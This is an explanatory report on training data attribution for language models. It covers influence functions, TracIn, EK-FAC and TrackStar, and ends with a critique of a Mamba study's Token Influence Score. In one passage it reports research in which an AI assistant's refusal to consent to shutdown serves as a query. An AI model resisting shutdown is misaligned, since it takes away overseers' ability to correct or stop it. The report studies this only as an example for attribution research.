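# Does the influence of training data on language model outputs grow with model size and data quality?

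## What it means for a training example to influence an output

Training data attribution is machine learning research that traces a model's outputs back to its training examples. A researcher takes an output from a language model and gives texts in the training data influence scores, which measure how much each text changed that output. *Under the Influence* (2026) lists the practical uses of attribution: debugging models, curating data, and paying the data's rights holders.

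Researchers have computed such scores for models with a few thousand to 52 billion parameters. We can't say whether the scores rise as models get larger or their data get better without first specifying what "influence" and "grows" mean, because each has several definitions. For the same reason, we can't yet say whether a higher score would be a sign of something else, such as more room to store information or more ways for a developer to steer the model.

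### Models, losses and queries

Given a stretch of text, a language model assigns a probability to every token (a word or a piece of a word) that might come next. Those probabilities depend on the model's adjustable numbers, called its parameters. The loss on a text, written $L(z,\theta)$ for a text $z$ and parameters $\theta$, measures how badly the model predicts that text. It is the sum of the negative logarithms of the probabilities the model gave to each token that actually came next. The higher those probabilities are, the lower the loss.

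The gradient of the loss, $\nabla L(z,\theta)$, is a list with one entry per parameter. Each entry is the rate at which the loss on $z$ would change if that parameter increased slightly. Training mostly consists of repeatedly computing gradients on batches of text and moving the parameters a small step in the opposite direction of the gradient.

Most of this happens in pretraining, on a very large body of general text called the pretraining corpus. In *Scalable Influence and Fact Tracing for Large Language Model Pretraining*, Chang, Rajagopal and colleagues (2024) used a corpus of 365 million passages and documents, about 160 billion tokens in all. They trained their largest model, which has 8 billion parameters, on two passes through it. Developers usually save the parameters at intervals during training, and each saved copy is called a checkpoint.

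A query is the output whose causes a researcher wants to find. Grosse, Bae and colleagues (2023), in *Studying Large Language Model Generalization with Influence Functions*, use a prompt and a completion as the query and try to explain the log-probability the model assigns to the completion given the prompt.

### The leave-one-out effect

The plainest definition of influence needs no calculus. Train a model on the whole corpus $D$. Train another on the same corpus without the text $z$. The leave-one-out effect of $z$ on a query $q$ is the difference between the two:

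$$\text{effect}(z,q)=\log p(q;\theta_{D})-\log p(q;\theta_{D\setminus z})$$

When the effect is positive, the model gives the query a higher probability than it would have without training on $z$. *Understanding Black-box Predictions via Influence Functions* (Koh and Liang, 2017) starts from this comparison, which is probably what most people mean when they say a text influenced an output.

A text's leave-one-out effect depends on the other texts in the corpus. If a corpus holds two copies of the only text that states some obscure fact, the model can still learn the fact when either copy is removed. Each copy therefore has an effect near zero, even though removing both would leave the model without the fact. *Estimating Training Data Influence by Tracing Gradient Descent* (Garima, Liu and colleagues, 2020) treats this as a defect of the definition, but it may be fairer to say that the definition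 correctly measures something narrow, the effect of removing one text alone. A developer who deletes duplicates from a corpus could raise the leave-one-out effects of the remaining texts without teaching the model anything new.

*Distributional Training Data Attribution*, by Mlodozeniec, Reid and colleagues, addresses another difficulty. Training starts from random parameters and draws its batches at random, so two runs on the same corpus produce different models. The difference between one run with $z$ and one run without it therefore reflects both the absence of $z$ and chance. Fixing the random seed doesn't fully solve this, because removing one text shifts later texts to slightly different places in the batches, which can be enough to lead training to quite different parameters. The paper instead compares the distribution of outcomes over many runs with $z$ to the distribution over many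 runs without it. In the simplest version, this means comparing two averages.

Measuring the leave-one-out effect of every example in the corpus of Chang and colleagues would take 365 million further pretraining runs, and even one is expensive. Modest checks also take substantial compute. *Where's the Indirect Evidence?* (2026), a study of how language models learn grammar, gives a figure of about 5,700 GPU-hours (hours on one graphics processor) for validating its attributions by retraining. Retraining for every example is too expensive, so researchers estimate the effects from a model they have already trained.

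### The influence function

Koh and Liang took their estimate from robust statistics, where researchers had long studied how much a single data point can change a fitted model. They give the text $z$ a little extra weight $\epsilon$ in the training loss, instead of deleting it, and calculate how fast the best parameters change as $\epsilon$ increases from zero.

Write $R(\theta)$ for the average loss over all $n$ training texts, and $\hat\theta$ for the parameters that minimise it. With the extra weight, the best parameters become $\hat\theta_\epsilon$, which minimise $R(\theta)+\epsilon L(z,\theta)$. At a minimum every slope is zero, so

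$$\nabla R(\hat\theta_\epsilon)+\epsilon\,\nabla L(z,\hat\theta_\epsilon)=0.$$

For a tiny $\epsilon$ the new minimum lies close to the old one. Call the small move between them $\Delta$. Near the old minimum, the slope of $R$ changes in proportion to the distance moved, and the constant of proportion is the curvature, or Hessian, $H$: the matrix of second derivatives of the training loss with respect to the parameters. Since the slope of $R$ at the old minimum was zero, its slope at the new one is roughly $H\Delta$. Put that into the equation, drop the terms that are smaller still, and solve:

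$$\Delta\approx-\epsilon\,H^{-1}\nabla L(z,\hat\theta).$$

That gives the move in the parameters. The move in the query follows from the chain rule: multiply $\Delta$ by the gradient of the query's log-probability. A log-probability is minus a loss, so the two minus signs cancel, and the log-probability of the query changes by about $\epsilon$ times

$$I(z,q)=\nabla L(q,\hat\theta)^{\top}\,H^{-1}\,\nabla L(z,\hat\theta).$$

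This is the influence function, the product of the query gradient, the inverse curvature, and the training gradient. Removing $z$ corresponds to $\epsilon=-1/n$ and adding a second copy to $\epsilon=+1/n$, so the estimated leave-one-out effect is $I(z,q)/n$.

The training gradient gives the direction and size of the change that training on $z$ would make to the parameters, and it tends to be larger for texts that the model predicts badly. The query gradient gives the direction in which the parameters would have to move to make the query more probable. If the two directions are similar, training on $z$ makes the query more probable.

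Koh and Liang describe the inverse curvature as the "resistance" of the other training points. One text can barely shift the parameters in directions where the training loss curves steeply, because the other examples hold them in place, but it can shift them much further where the loss is nearly flat. If a model has two parameters and the query and training gradients are both (1, 1), the dot product of the gradients is 2, half from each parameter. With a curvature of 10 for one parameter and 0.1 for the other, the influence becomes 1/10 + 1/0.1 = 10.1, and nearly all of it comes from the flatter direction. Leaving out the curvature can also give the influence the wrong sign. When Koh and Liang left it out for a simple classifier of handwritten 1s and 7s, every training image of a 7 appeared to help with a test image of a 7, although many of them hurt.

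Koh and Liang found that the estimate closely matched real retraining for a simple classifier of handwritten digits. For a convolutional network with 2,616 parameters, which had not finished converging, the correlation between predicted and actual changes was 0.86 over the 100 most influential images. These results are encouraging, but both models were very small. The derivation assumes that the training loss has a single lowest point and that training has reached it, and large language models meet neither condition. Grosse and colleagues therefore estimate instead how a model would respond if it had to stay near its trained parameters, and they add damping, a constant that makes the curvature matrix invertible.

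The meaning of an influence score's sign differs between papers. Koh and Liang track the loss on the query, so a helpful example has a negative score. *Explaining Black Box Predictions and Unveiling Data Artifacts through Influence Functions* (2020) reverses the sign, so a positive score means the model would lose confidence without the example. Garima and colleagues use the terms "proponents" and "opponents" instead of "helpful" and "harmful" examples. The formula above follows Grosse and colleagues, so a positive score means that the training text makes the query more probable.

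### Three estimators

For a model with 52 billion parameters, the curvature matrix would have about $2.7\times10^{21}$ entries, too many to store, let alone invert. The main estimators differ mostly in how they work around this limit.

TracIn, from Garima and colleagues, does without curvature. Each time training takes a step on the text $z$, the loss on the query moves a little, and the ideal TracIn score is the total fall in the query's loss over all those steps. Nobody can replay a whole training run for every query, so the practical version approximates each fall by a product of gradients and evaluates it only at saved checkpoints, with $\eta_i$ for the step size at checkpoint $i$:

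$$\text{TracIn}(z,q)\approx\sum_i \eta_i\,\nabla L(z,\theta_i)\cdot\nabla L(q,\theta_i)$$

*Training Data Influence Analysis and Estimation* (2022) explains that TracIn keeps the training set fixed and follows the model through time, while the other methods are based on a hypothetical change to the training set. TracIn therefore measures something other than a leave-one-out effect. The two copies of the obscure-fact text would each get credit for the steps on which the model learned something from them. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026) notes that the handful of checkpoints used as a shortcut may give a poor picture of the whole run.

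EK-FAC (eigenvalue-corrected Kronecker-factored approximate curvature) keeps the curvature but simplifies it. *Fast Approximate Natural Gradient Descent in a Kronecker-factored Eigenbasis* (2018) introduced the method to speed up training, and Grosse and colleagues adapted it to estimate influence. It treats the network's layers as independent, which reduces the full curvature matrix to one block per layer. Within a layer, it treats the incoming signals as independent of the gradients that flow back, so two small matrices can replace each block. For a layer with 1,000 inputs and 1,000 outputs, two 1,000-by-1,000 matrices replace a block with a million rows and a million columns. The eigenvalue correction then uses the gradients to re-estimate how much they vary along each of the directions defined by the small matrices. Grosse and colleagues apply EK-FAC only to the multilayer perceptron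 layers, which hold most of a transformer's parameters, and treat the attention layers as fixed.

TrackStar, from Chang and colleagues, is designed to search an entire corpus. It divides each entry of a gradient by that entry's typical size, reduces the result to 65,536 numbers by random projection, and applies a curvature correction that also reduces the weight of whatever all the queries in a task have in common. Then it rescales every gradient to length one. The score is the dot product of two such vectors, which is their cosine similarity, so it cannot exceed 1. Rescaling keeps long, irrelevant passages with large gradients from crowding the top of the ranking, but the resulting score only ranks the texts for a query and doesn't estimate how far the query's log-probability would move.

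All three require computing a gradient for every candidate text. Doing this for a full corpus takes about as much compute as pretraining, which is why Grosse and colleagues scanned samples of at least 10 million sequences for most of their experiments. Chang and colleagues computed gradients for their whole corpus once and saved them in compressed form in an 87-terabyte index.

### What "influence grows" can mean

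If someone scores the training data for a small model and a large one and claims that influence has grown, that claim could be based on at least four different findings.

Growing influence may mean a higher average score, but what a higher average means depends heavily on the estimator. Grosse and colleagues report influence on a scale where 1 means that one added copy of a text raises the log-probability of the completion by 1, which multiplies its probability by about 2.7. Scores above 0.1 are rare, and no text reaches 1 for the eight queries they plot. A TrackStar average is an average of cosines. *Explaining Black Box Predictions and Unveiling Data Artifacts through Influence Functions* standardises the scores for each query, so they average zero for every model. When training uses one example per step, ideal TracIn scores add up exactly to the total fall in the query's loss over training.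 Their average is that fall divided by the number of texts, so if two models start from the same loss and train on the same corpus, the one that ends up better at predicting the query necessarily has the higher average.

Influence may instead have become more concentrated, with fewer texts accounting for more of the total. In a model with 22 billion parameters, Grosse and colleagues found that the top 1% of sequences accounted for between 12% and 52% of the positive influence, depending on the query. They call this measure crude because it ignores negative scores. Concentration also depends only on each text's share of the total, so doubling every score would leave it unchanged. Influence can be concentrated even when each text matters very little. Anthropic's *Tracing model outputs to the training data*, a plain-language account of the same research, reports that a small fraction of the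 data makes up most of the influence, yet the influence of any single sequence is far below the information content of a typical sentence.

A third possibility is that the high-scoring texts come to resemble the query in meaning rather than only in wording. One query of Grosse and colleagues is an AI assistant's refusal to consent to being shut down. For their smallest model, with 810 million parameters, the top texts share words such as "continue" and "existing" with the query but are otherwise unrelated to it. For the 52-billion-parameter model, the top text is a scene from a novel in which a ship's computer pleads with its crew to stay. To establish this kind of growth, someone has to read the texts or build a classifier to do it, and only the order of the scores matters. *Under the Influence* warns that a text may score high because of a feature that merely happens to accompany the one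 under study.

The influence of training data may have grown in the sense that removing a text changes the output more. This sense is closest to the everyday meaning of "influence", and only an intervention can establish it. *From Reweighting to Rewriting* (2026) reports that, in recent studies, influence estimates can correspond only weakly to what happens when researchers actually reweight or filter a language model's data. When retraining isn't feasible, Chang and colleagues use an intervention that needs less compute, which they call a tail-patch. They train the finished model for one more step on a single retrieved text and measure how much more probable the query becomes. Across their factual queries, texts picked by TrackStar raised the probability by 2.11% on average. BM25, a standard keyword search, was much better at finding passages that state the fact in question, but the texts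 it picked raised the probability by only 0.83%.

As model size grows, some of the four measures of influence can rise while others fall. In a hypothetical example, ten training texts bear on the query "The capital of Peru is", with the completion "Lima". In a small model, the top text scores 0.08 and the other nine score 0.05 each. In a large model, the top text scores 0.20 and the other nine score 0.01 each. The average score falls from 0.053 to 0.029, but influence becomes more concentrated, with the top text's share of the total rising from 15% to 69%. Resemblance in meaning also increases, because the small model's top text is a business article about raising capital in Peru, while the large model's is a Spanish encyclopaedia entry on Lima. However, retraining each model without its top text lowers the log-probability of "Lima" by 0.07 in the small model and only 0.03 in the large one,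 so the real effect is smaller in the large model and its score of 0.20 was an overestimate.

A similar case appears in real data from Grosse and colleagues, who examined an answer in which an AI assistant turns down a proposal to trade harmlessness against helpfulness. Excluding texts whose scores came from only a few tokens, the top text for the 810-million-parameter model scored 0.681 and was a comment on parody and misinformation that shares the phrase "race to the bottom" with the answer. The top text for the 52-billion-parameter model scored only 0.126, although it discussed how to design an AI agent's objectives and so matched the substance of the answer far better.

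"Influence" can also refer to the effect of a prompt rather than of training examples. *Controllability Analysis of State Space-based Language Model* (Mabrok and Zafari, 2025) uses "Influence Score" for the effect of a token in the prompt on a model's later internal states and outputs. This Token Influence Score could double while every training example's leave-one-out effect stayed the same.

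## The Mamba study: influence of prompt tokens

In November 2025, Mabrok and Zafari reported that their Token Influence Score rises with the size of a language model and the quality of its training data. They computed it for three models built on Mamba, an alternative to the transformer design behind most language models. The smallest model had the lowest average score, and a larger model trained on a filtered corpus had the highest. They concluded that the score is a "robust proxy for model capacity" and that inputs have more control over the future state of a model trained on the better corpus.

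The measurements may well be right, but whether they support those conclusions depends on which quantities are summed to get the score. That in turn depends on how Mamba carries information from one token to the next.

### State-space models

Mamba is a state-space model. A transformer stores something for every token in its context, so its memory use grows with the text. A state-space model has a memory of fixed size, a list of numbers known as the hidden state, and updates it at every token. In each layer, with $x_k$ for the input at token $k$, $h_k$ for the hidden state and $y_k$ for the output, the update is

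$$h_k=\bar A_k h_{k-1}+\bar B_k x_k,\qquad y_k=C_k h_k+D x_k.$$

$\bar A_k$ determines how much of the old state the layer keeps, $\bar B_k$ how the new token enters the state, and $C_k$ how the state contributes to the output. $D$ passes the input directly to the output.

Earlier state-space models used the same matrices for every token. *Mamba* (Gu and Dao, 2023) makes $B$, $C$ and a step size $\Delta$ depend on the current token. The step size sets how much of the old state the model keeps and how heavily it weights the new token. For a one-number state with $A=-1$, the formulas reduce to $\bar a=e^{-\Delta}$ and $\bar b=(1-e^{-\Delta})\,b$. When $\Delta$ is 0.01, the model keeps 99% of the old state and weights the new token by 1% of $b$; when $\Delta$ is 2, it keeps 14% and weights the new token by 86% of $b$. A trained model can therefore use a small $\Delta$ to pass over a filler word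 and a large $\Delta$ to clear its memory when the subject changes.

The layer then multiplies the output by a gate, and another matrix, the output projection, maps the result back into the rest of the network. The smallest model in the study has 24 of these layers, and the two larger models have 64 each.

### Controllability and observability

The score borrows two concepts from control theory, the mathematics of steering systems that change over time. One is *controllability*, which means that inputs can drive a system's state from any starting point to any end point in finite time. *When control meets large language models* (2026), a survey of the overlap between the two fields, gives the standard test, which is whether a certain matrix has full rank.

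The test is easy to derive when the matrices are fixed. If the state has $N$ numbers and starts at zero, then after $N$ inputs it equals

$$h_N=A^{N-1}Bx_1+\dots+ABx_{N-1}+Bx_N.$$

Every state the inputs can reach is therefore a linear combination of the columns of $B, AB,\dots,A^{N-1}B$. If those columns span all $N$ dimensions, the inputs can reach every state.

Suppose the state has two numbers that each keep 90% of their value at each step, and every input adds the same amount to both. The two numbers will always be equal, so no sequence of inputs can reach the state (1, 0). The columns are (1, 1) and (0.9, 0.9), which point in the same direction. If the second number keeps only 50% of its value, the columns become (1, 1) and (0.9, 0.5), and two inputs can reach any state.

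*Observability* means that someone who sees only the inputs and outputs could work out the state. With no further input, the outputs are $Ch$, $CAh$, $CA^2h$ and so on, so the rows $C, CA,\dots,CA^{N-1}$ must span all $N$ dimensions. If $C$ multiplies one of the numbers in the state by zero, and that number never feeds into the others, it never affects the output.

Both tests give only a yes or no answer. Engineers measure the degree of controllability with the controllability Gramian, $\sum_t A^tBB^\top(A^\top)^t$. Moving the state along an eigenvector with a small eigenvalue takes a large input. *GHOST* (2026), a method for removing unneeded parts of the hidden state in the later Mamba2 architecture, estimates both properties from data. It measures the controllability of each part of the state by its variance over a set of texts, and its effect on later outputs by the curvature of the output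 energy.

The rank test assumes fixed matrices, so it doesn't directly apply to Mamba, whose matrices change from token to token. The theory also allows inputs of any size, whereas a prompt can supply only inputs from a finite vocabulary. According to *When control meets large language models*, a family of models called Sparse Mamba builds in controllability by forcing the matrices into a form that guarantees full rank, and its developers report that this improves text prediction.

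### The Token Influence Score

Mabrok and Zafari (2025) introduced the score in *X-VMamba* to measure which parts of a medical image affect a Mamba-based classifier, which processes an image as a sequence of small patches. They first measured how strongly each patch affects the final hidden state. Each step shrinks the effect of earlier patches, so early patches scored close to zero, and the high scores clustered in the corners of the image where the scans begin and end. They judged this to be an artefact, because such classifiers average the outputs from all positions rather than using the final state alone. The revised score therefore sums a patch's effects on every output from its own position onwards.

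The language study repeats this justification, including the passage about averaging. But a language model computes the next token's probabilities from the last position, not from an average of its outputs over positions. A sum over all later outputs can describe a token's total effect on everything that follows, but it doesn't measure the effect on the next token.

For token $k$ in a text of $L$ tokens, the Token Influence Score in one layer is

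$$S_k=\sum_{j=k}^{L}\left\|\frac{\partial y_j}{\partial x_k}\right\|_F .$$

The expression inside the bars is a Jacobian, a table of the rates at which each number in output $j$ changes with each number in input $k$. The Frobenius norm, the square root of the sum of the squared entries, reduces the table to one number. The recurrence gives the Jacobian as $C_j\bar A_j\cdots\bar A_{k+1}\bar B_k$, or just $C_k\bar B_k$ for the token's own output if $D$ is negligible. A token therefore scores high if it enters the state strongly, fades slowly and affects parts of the state that the layer reads out strongly.

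Take a state of one number, with $b=c=1$, the same $a$ at every step, and a text of 10 tokens. A small change in the first token changes the first output by the same amount, the second by $a$ times that amount, and the third by $a^2$ times, so

$$S_1=1+a+a^2+\dots+a^9=\frac{1-a^{10}}{1-a}.$$

The first token scores 2.0 if $a=0.5$ and 6.5 if $a=0.9$. The last token scores 1 in both cases, because no outputs follow it. The average over all 10 tokens is 1.8 if $a=0.5$ and 4.1 if $a=0.9$. A longer text raises the average even though the model stays the same. At $a=0.9$, doubling the text to 20 tokens raises it from 4.1 to 6.0.

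The formula and algorithm in Mabrok and Zafari's paper would give 3.0 and 7.1 for the first token. They mix two conventions for numbering the steps, so each later term lacks one factor of $a$ and the undecayed contribution counts twice. If their code has the same error, it affects all three models and is unlikely to explain the differences between them.

The printed algorithm departs from the definition in other ways that may matter more. It uses $B$ where the definition has $\bar B$, so it ignores the current token's step size when computing what that token adds to the state. In the earlier example with $\Delta=0.01$, only 1% of $b$ enters the state, but the token gets the same score as if all of $b$ did. The algorithm also takes absolute values before summing over the hidden state. If a token adds 1 to each of two numbers in the state and the layer outputs their difference, the output doesn't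 change, but the token scores 2 for its immediate effect alone.

The definition itself omits part of a token's influence, because the Jacobian treats the matrices as constants. In Mamba, changing a token also changes that token's step size, $B$ and $C$. *Understanding and Mitigating Bottlenecks of State Space Models* (Wang, Cai and colleagues, 2025) uses a similar measure, the derivative of one output with respect to one input token, but includes these indirect effects.

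A high score also doesn't imply that a system is controllable in the engineers' sense. In the earlier example where the state's two numbers always stay equal, if each input adds 10 to both and the layer outputs their sum, the first of 10 tokens scores 130, although the inputs can't steer the two numbers separately. The controllable version, in which one number keeps 90% and the other 50% and each input adds 1 to each, scores only 8.5. The score measures how far a small change in an input moves the outputs, so it can be high even when the inputs can't reach most of the system's states.

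### Three models and six experiments

Mabrok and Zafari compared mamba-130m (130 million parameters), mamba-2.8b (2.8 billion) and mamba-2.8b-slimpj (also 2.8 billion, but trained on the SlimPajama corpus). Each model received a prompt and generated up to 20, 30 or 40 tokens, depending on the experiment. The score for a run is the mean over all prompt and generated tokens.

One experiment used a single prompt, "The capital of France is", at five sampling temperatures, which set how randomly the model picks each token. Another used ten prompts of each of five types, from factual questions to story openings. Three more experiments each used three groups of ten prompts. One varied the share of content words (such as nouns and verbs) and function words (such as "the" and "of"), one tracked scores through the layers, and one varied where the critical information appeared. The last experiment used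 ten sentences, each in its original form and in four altered versions, with articles removed, typos added, a synonym substituted or the words reordered. The six experiments total 195 runs per model.

The experiment on prompt types gave these mean scores (the ratios are computed from them):

| Prompt type | mamba-130m | mamba-2.8b | mamba-2.8b-slimpj | Ratio, 2.8b to 130m | Ratio, slimpj to 2.8b |
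|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Factual | 112 | 193 | 271 | 1.72 | 1.40 |
| Reasoning | 127 | 214 | 292 | 1.69 | 1.36 |
| Creative | 112 | 205 | 300 | 1.83 | 1.46 |
| Technical | 116 | 194 | 279 | 1.67 | 1.44 |
| Ambiguous | 100 | 190 | 273 | 1.90 | 1.44 |

The models rank in the same order in every row, and Mabrok and Zafari report the same order in all six experiments. The choice of prompts is therefore unlikely to explain the ranking. A cause that affects a model's scores on every prompt, such as a difference in the scale of its internal numbers, could still explain it.

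Differences between prompt types are much smaller, and the study interprets them in two ways. The results section describes influence as rising systematically with prompt complexity, while the discussion calls the scores "remarkably stable" across types and describes Mamba as a generalist. The numbers fit the second interpretation better, since the highest-scoring type exceeds the lowest by only 11% in mamba-2.8b-slimpj and 13% in mamba-2.8b.

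Temperature had no clear effect. The rank correlation between temperature and score was 0.0 for mamba-130m, 0.7 for mamba-2.8b and −0.3 for mamba-2.8b-slimpj. The correlation is positive in only one of the two larger models, although Mabrok and Zafari see a mild positive correlation in the larger models. With five temperatures, a correlation of at least 0.7 in either direction arises by chance about 23% of the time.

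Average scores rose steeply with depth. In mamba-130m, they were 19 in the first third of the layers, 75 in the middle third and 217 in the last third. They were 43, 190 and 283 in mamba-2.8b, and 73, 250 and 457 in mamba-2.8b-slimpj. Mamba-2.8b's advantage over mamba-130m was smallest in the late layers, which contribute most to the overall average. It scored about 2.3 times as high as mamba-130m in the early layers, 2.5 times as high in the middle layers and 1.3 times as high in the late layers.

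### No training example enters the score

The formula includes no training examples, training loss, or comparison with a model trained on other data. Training affects the score through the model's weights, but the score doesn't measure how much each training text contributed.

The abstract's wording makes it easy to confuse token scores with the influence of training examples. Mabrok and Zafari write that the score "scales directly with model size and training data", by which they mean that models trained on different corpora have different token scores. To connect token scores to the influence of training examples, they would have had to measure how the scores change when a document is left out of training.

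### The size trend

The trend with model size is based on two sizes, because the third model has as many parameters as the second. Mabrok and Zafari still state a scaling law. They describe the growth as "near-linear" in the number of parameters, $N_{\text{params}}$, but write it as $I_{\text{mean}}\propto\log(N_{\text{params}})$, where $I_{\text{mean}}$ is the mean score.

These are very different claims, and neither fits. Mamba-2.8b has about 21.5 times as many parameters as mamba-130m, so linear growth would multiply the score by 21.5. Strict proportionality to the logarithm predicts a ratio of

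$$\frac{\log(2.8\times10^{9})}{\log(1.3\times10^{8})}\approx1.16,$$

whereas the factual prompts gave 1.72. A logarithm plus a constant would fit the two points exactly, but so would any other curve with two adjustable constants. A power law with an exponent of about 0.18 does equally well.

The developers of Mamba also released models of intermediate size, with 370 million, 790 million and 1.4 billion parameters, trained on the same number of tokens from the same corpus. Testing these could show whether the score rises steadily with model size. It might not determine the shape of the curve, because the two candidates give similar predictions. At 790 million parameters, the logarithm with a constant predicts a factual score of about 160 and the power law about 154.

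The models' scores could also differ because each model processed different text. The factual prompt "The chemical formula for water is" has six words, and the model then adds up to 40 tokens of its own, so most of the tokens in the average can come from text that only one of the models generated. If the smaller model tends to repeat itself or stop early, that could change its score. Running every model on the same fixed text would remove the problem with almost no extra work.

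### The data-quality trend

The claim about data quality rests on one comparison between mamba-2.8b and mamba-2.8b-slimpj. Mabrok and Zafari describe the first model's corpus as general-purpose and the second's as high-quality and filtered. They don't mention that the second model was trained on twice as many tokens.

Together AI's announcement, *Mamba-3B-SlimPJ* (2023), reports that the developers trained the SlimPajama model on 600 billion tokens and the earlier model on 300 billion, from a collection called the Pile. The model card, state-spaces' *Mamba-2.8b-slimpj*, confirms the 600 billion. The developers kept the other training settings the same, except that they made the training step size shrink over a longer schedule. The amount of training, its schedule and the corpus therefore all changed, and any of them could have raised the score by 40%.

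SlimPajama and the Pile also differ in more than quality, because SlimPajama is a cleaned and deduplicated version of a different collection, RedPajama. A test of cleaning would compare a model trained on SlimPajama with one trained on RedPajama for the same number of tokens. A single training run on each would still not show how much the score varies between runs on identical data.

### The units of the score

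Another problem is that the score depends on the units of a layer's output, which can change without changing what the model does. Testing more model sizes and matching every corpus would not fix this. The derivation is original to this report.

Suppose we multiply $C$ and $D$ by 10 in every layer of a trained Mamba model. $C$ is a linear function of the token, so we can scale it by multiplying the weights that produce it. The output $y_k=C_kh_k+Dx_k$ becomes ten times as large, and remains so after the gate. If we then divide the output projection by 10, the two changes cancel, and every later layer receives the same numbers as before. For every text, the model therefore gives every possible next token the same probability as before.

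However, each Jacobian in the score contains $C$ once, so every score would be ten times as high. Mamba-130m's score on the factual prompts would rise from 112 to 1,120, four times the score of mamba-2.8b-slimpj, but the model would still write exactly the same text. Its parameter count, what it has memorised, and how prompts can steer it would also stay the same.

Nothing in training forces the units to agree, even if nobody rescales models like this and standard initial values keep the units roughly alike. A longer run could shift the balance between $C$ and the output projection, which would change the score without changing how much the tokens matter to the predictions. This doesn't prove that the observed ratios of 1.72 and 1.40 come from units. Units also affect the comparison between layers, so the steep rise with depth may partly reflect larger internal numbers in late layers.

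The score is also a doubtful proxy for capacity. The two larger models have the same parameter count, yet their scores differ by 40%. If capacity means something other than parameter count, such as how much a model can store, the study has no independent measurement of it to compare with the score.

### Content words, noise and position

Mabrok and Zafari also draw conclusions about what the models do with particular tokens, but the study is less consistent on this than on its main trend.

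According to the abstract, mamba-2.8b-slimpj is the only model that ranks content words above function words, a behaviour that appears only at scale. This contradicts the results section, where content tokens scored higher in all three models, with a gap of 15–20% in mamba-2.8b-slimpj. If the results section is correct, the models differ only in degree. Even if the abstract is correct, size alone can't explain the difference, because mamba-2.8b is just as large and lacks the behaviour.

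The conclusions about noise depend on how one interprets a fall in the score. Typos raised the average score by 6.2% in mamba-130m, while every disturbance lowered it by 2–7% in mamba-2.8b-slimpj. Mabrok and Zafari interpret the rise as confusion and the fall as a sign of a stable system that filters out noise. Elsewhere, however, they treat a higher score as a strength, so they credit mamba-2.8b-slimpj both for its high scores and for a drop in them. Robustness normally means that the output stays correct when the input is corrupted, and a lower token score doesn't establish that. Testing it would require comparing the models' answers to the clean and corrupted prompts.

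The Mamba study reports that prompt tokens score higher than generated tokens, with a ratio of late to early scores between 0.75 and 0.97. This follows at least partly from the formula, because early tokens have more outputs after them to add to their sum. In the one-number example, the first of ten tokens scores higher than the last even though the system treats all ten identically. The study interprets the difference as the model correctly identifying the user's prompt as the main driver of the output, but the ratio does not seem to be enough to support this.

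They also report a strong bias towards recent tokens and advise users to put critical instructions at the end of a prompt. Their evidence is that prompts in mamba-2.8b-slimpj had an average score of 282 when the critical information came last and 254 when it came first. But these are averages over whole runs and don't isolate the critical words. The prompts printed as examples also differ in length and wording, either of which could account for an 11% difference. And the vision paper had introduced the sum over outputs to remove the bias towards recent inputs from the measurement.

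The bias is probably real, and other research supports it much better. Wang and colleagues proved that in models like Mamba, the effect of a token on a later output falls exponentially with the distance between them. They also measured this decay in Mamba models of several sizes and found it both at initialisation, before any training, and during training.

They also tested how the decay affects a model's answers. They trained a Mamba model to classify small images, each presented as a sequence of 1,024 pixels, and read the classification from a token at the end. Corrupting the last 32 pixels reduced accuracy from 67.4% to 12.6%, while corrupting the first 32 reduced it only to 65.8%. A transformer trained on the same task lost more accuracy from corruption at the start than at the end. This test measures changes in the model's output, so the result doesn't depend on the units of any internal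 quantity. The concentration of influence at the end of the sequence can therefore be a real property of a model whose answer is read from there, although Mabrok and Zafari had dismissed it as an artefact for image classifiers that average over positions.

### Concessions and missing controls

Mabrok and Zafari acknowledge that the score is an aggregate, that three models is a small sample, and that a comparison with transformers still needs to be done. They don't discuss the doubled training tokens or the units of the score.

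Mabrok and Zafari explain the mathematics more fully in their vision paper. They write that the analysis treats each layer as a separate linear system and leaves out the activation functions, normalisation, gates and residual connections (paths by which information skips a layer) that link one layer to the next. So the score can't yet trace an input through the whole network to the final answer. They also claim there that the score is "faithful by construction", meaning that a high score must imply a high influence on the output. That claim can hold at most within a layer, because a token could score high in a layer whose output the gate then multiplies by nearly zero.

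The language study did not compute the token score for untrained models with the dimensions of mamba-130m and mamba-2.8b, a control suggested by Wang and colleagues' measurements at initialisation. If the larger untrained model already scored 1.7 times as high as the smaller one, the trend with size would come from the architecture and the initial values rather than from learning. If the two scored alike, training would be the more likely cause.

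Measuring effects on output probabilities would avoid the problem of units. One could remove or replace a token in the prompt and record how much the probabilities of the following tokens change. In *Mamba Knockout for Unraveling Factual Information Flow*, Endy, Grosbard and colleagues intervene more precisely on both Mamba and Mamba2, blocking the flow of information between chosen tokens inside the network to trace how a model retrieves a fact. If removing high-scoring tokens changed the predictions most, and this held across model sizes, there would be much stronger evidence that the score measures influence.

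Later work discusses the vision version of the score but doesn't test the claims about language models. *MambaLIFT* (Kakati and Puhan, 2026) lists controllability analysis among the existing methods for explaining state-space models and describes it as measuring how inputs influence internal states. Its own method instead divides the change in an image classifier's output, relative to a reference image, among the pixels and the internal mechanisms, so that the parts add up exactly to the change.

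Kakati and Puhan then replaced pixels to test whether the highly ranked ones mattered. Their method did better than an established alternative on both classifiers they tested when the replacement was a uniform average colour, but not when the pixels were blurred. They also found that the contributions of the internal mechanisms add up exactly in theory, but not when one intervenes on the mechanisms. They conclude that their decomposition accounts for the output but doesn't establish what caused it, although it is tied to the model's final output in a way that the Token Influence Score is not.

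## Why scores from different models are hard to compare

For Grosse and colleagues' query about trading harmlessness against helpfulness, the top score fell from 0.681 in their smallest model to 0.126 in their largest. The drop could mean that single texts matter less to a larger model, but it could also come from how the score works. A training-example score depends on much besides the data, including its units, as the Token Influence Score did in the Mamba study.

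### Two models with the same predictions

Two models with one parameter each can make the same predictions but have different gradients. Suppose the first predicts $f=wx$ and the second $f=10vx$. They make the same prediction for every input whenever $w=10v$, for instance when $w=2$ and $v=0.2$. The loss is $\tfrac12(f-y)^2$, the error on an example is $r=f-y$, and $x=1$ throughout. The gradient is then $r$ in the first model and $10r$ in the second, because a small change in $v$ moves the prediction ten times as far as the same change in $w$.

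The gradient dot product between a training example $z$ and a query $q$ is $r_qr_z$ in the first model and $100\,r_qr_z$ in the second. Anyone who compared the models by this number would conclude that the data had 100 times as much influence on the second. But the curvature is also 100 times larger there (100 against 1), so the exact influence function gives the same answer for both:

$$\frac{r_q\,r_z}{1}=\frac{(10r_q)(10r_z)}{100}=r_qr_z.$$

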